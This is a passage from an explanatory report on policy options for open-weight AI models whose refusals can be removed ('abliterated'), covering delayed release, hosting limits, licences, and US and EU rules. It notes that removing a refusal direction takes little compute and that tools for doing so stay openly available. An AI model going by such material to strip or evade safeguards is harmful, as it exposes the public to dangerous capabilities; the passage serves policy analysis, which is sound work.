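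If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can delay release to give defenders time to prepare. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model. Only selected security partners had access during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But two weeks is a short time to fix and update widely used software. Delay also helps less with threats that a software update can't fix, such as biological weapons.

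Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can also limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, cited by WXXI News. Requiring sites to do so would make edited models harder to find, but people could share them elsewhere or make their own. Weidmann says he is already working to keep his tool available in case hosts remove such models. Companies that sell hosted access are easier to regulate because they have customers and a business to lose. Lawmakers could require them to check customers' identities and block the most dangerous requests.

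### Licences and legislation

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. A stricter licence could forbid removing safeguards or offering an edited version as a service. Those terms might deter an established company, but the developer would struggle to enforce them against anonymous users, especially in other countries.

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". The sites that host the models and the tools for making them are not black markets, as WYSU (2026) points out, because anyone can use them openly.

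Federal rules did not address the problem. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest US developers would voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the framework exempts all open-source models and that no other federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but largely lets them choose the safeguards.

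The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers of models that pose this risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not specifically require them to test a version with its refusals removed.

The Act also puts most of these duties on the original developer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a refusal direction takes far less than that, so someone who does it would usually not have a provider's duties.
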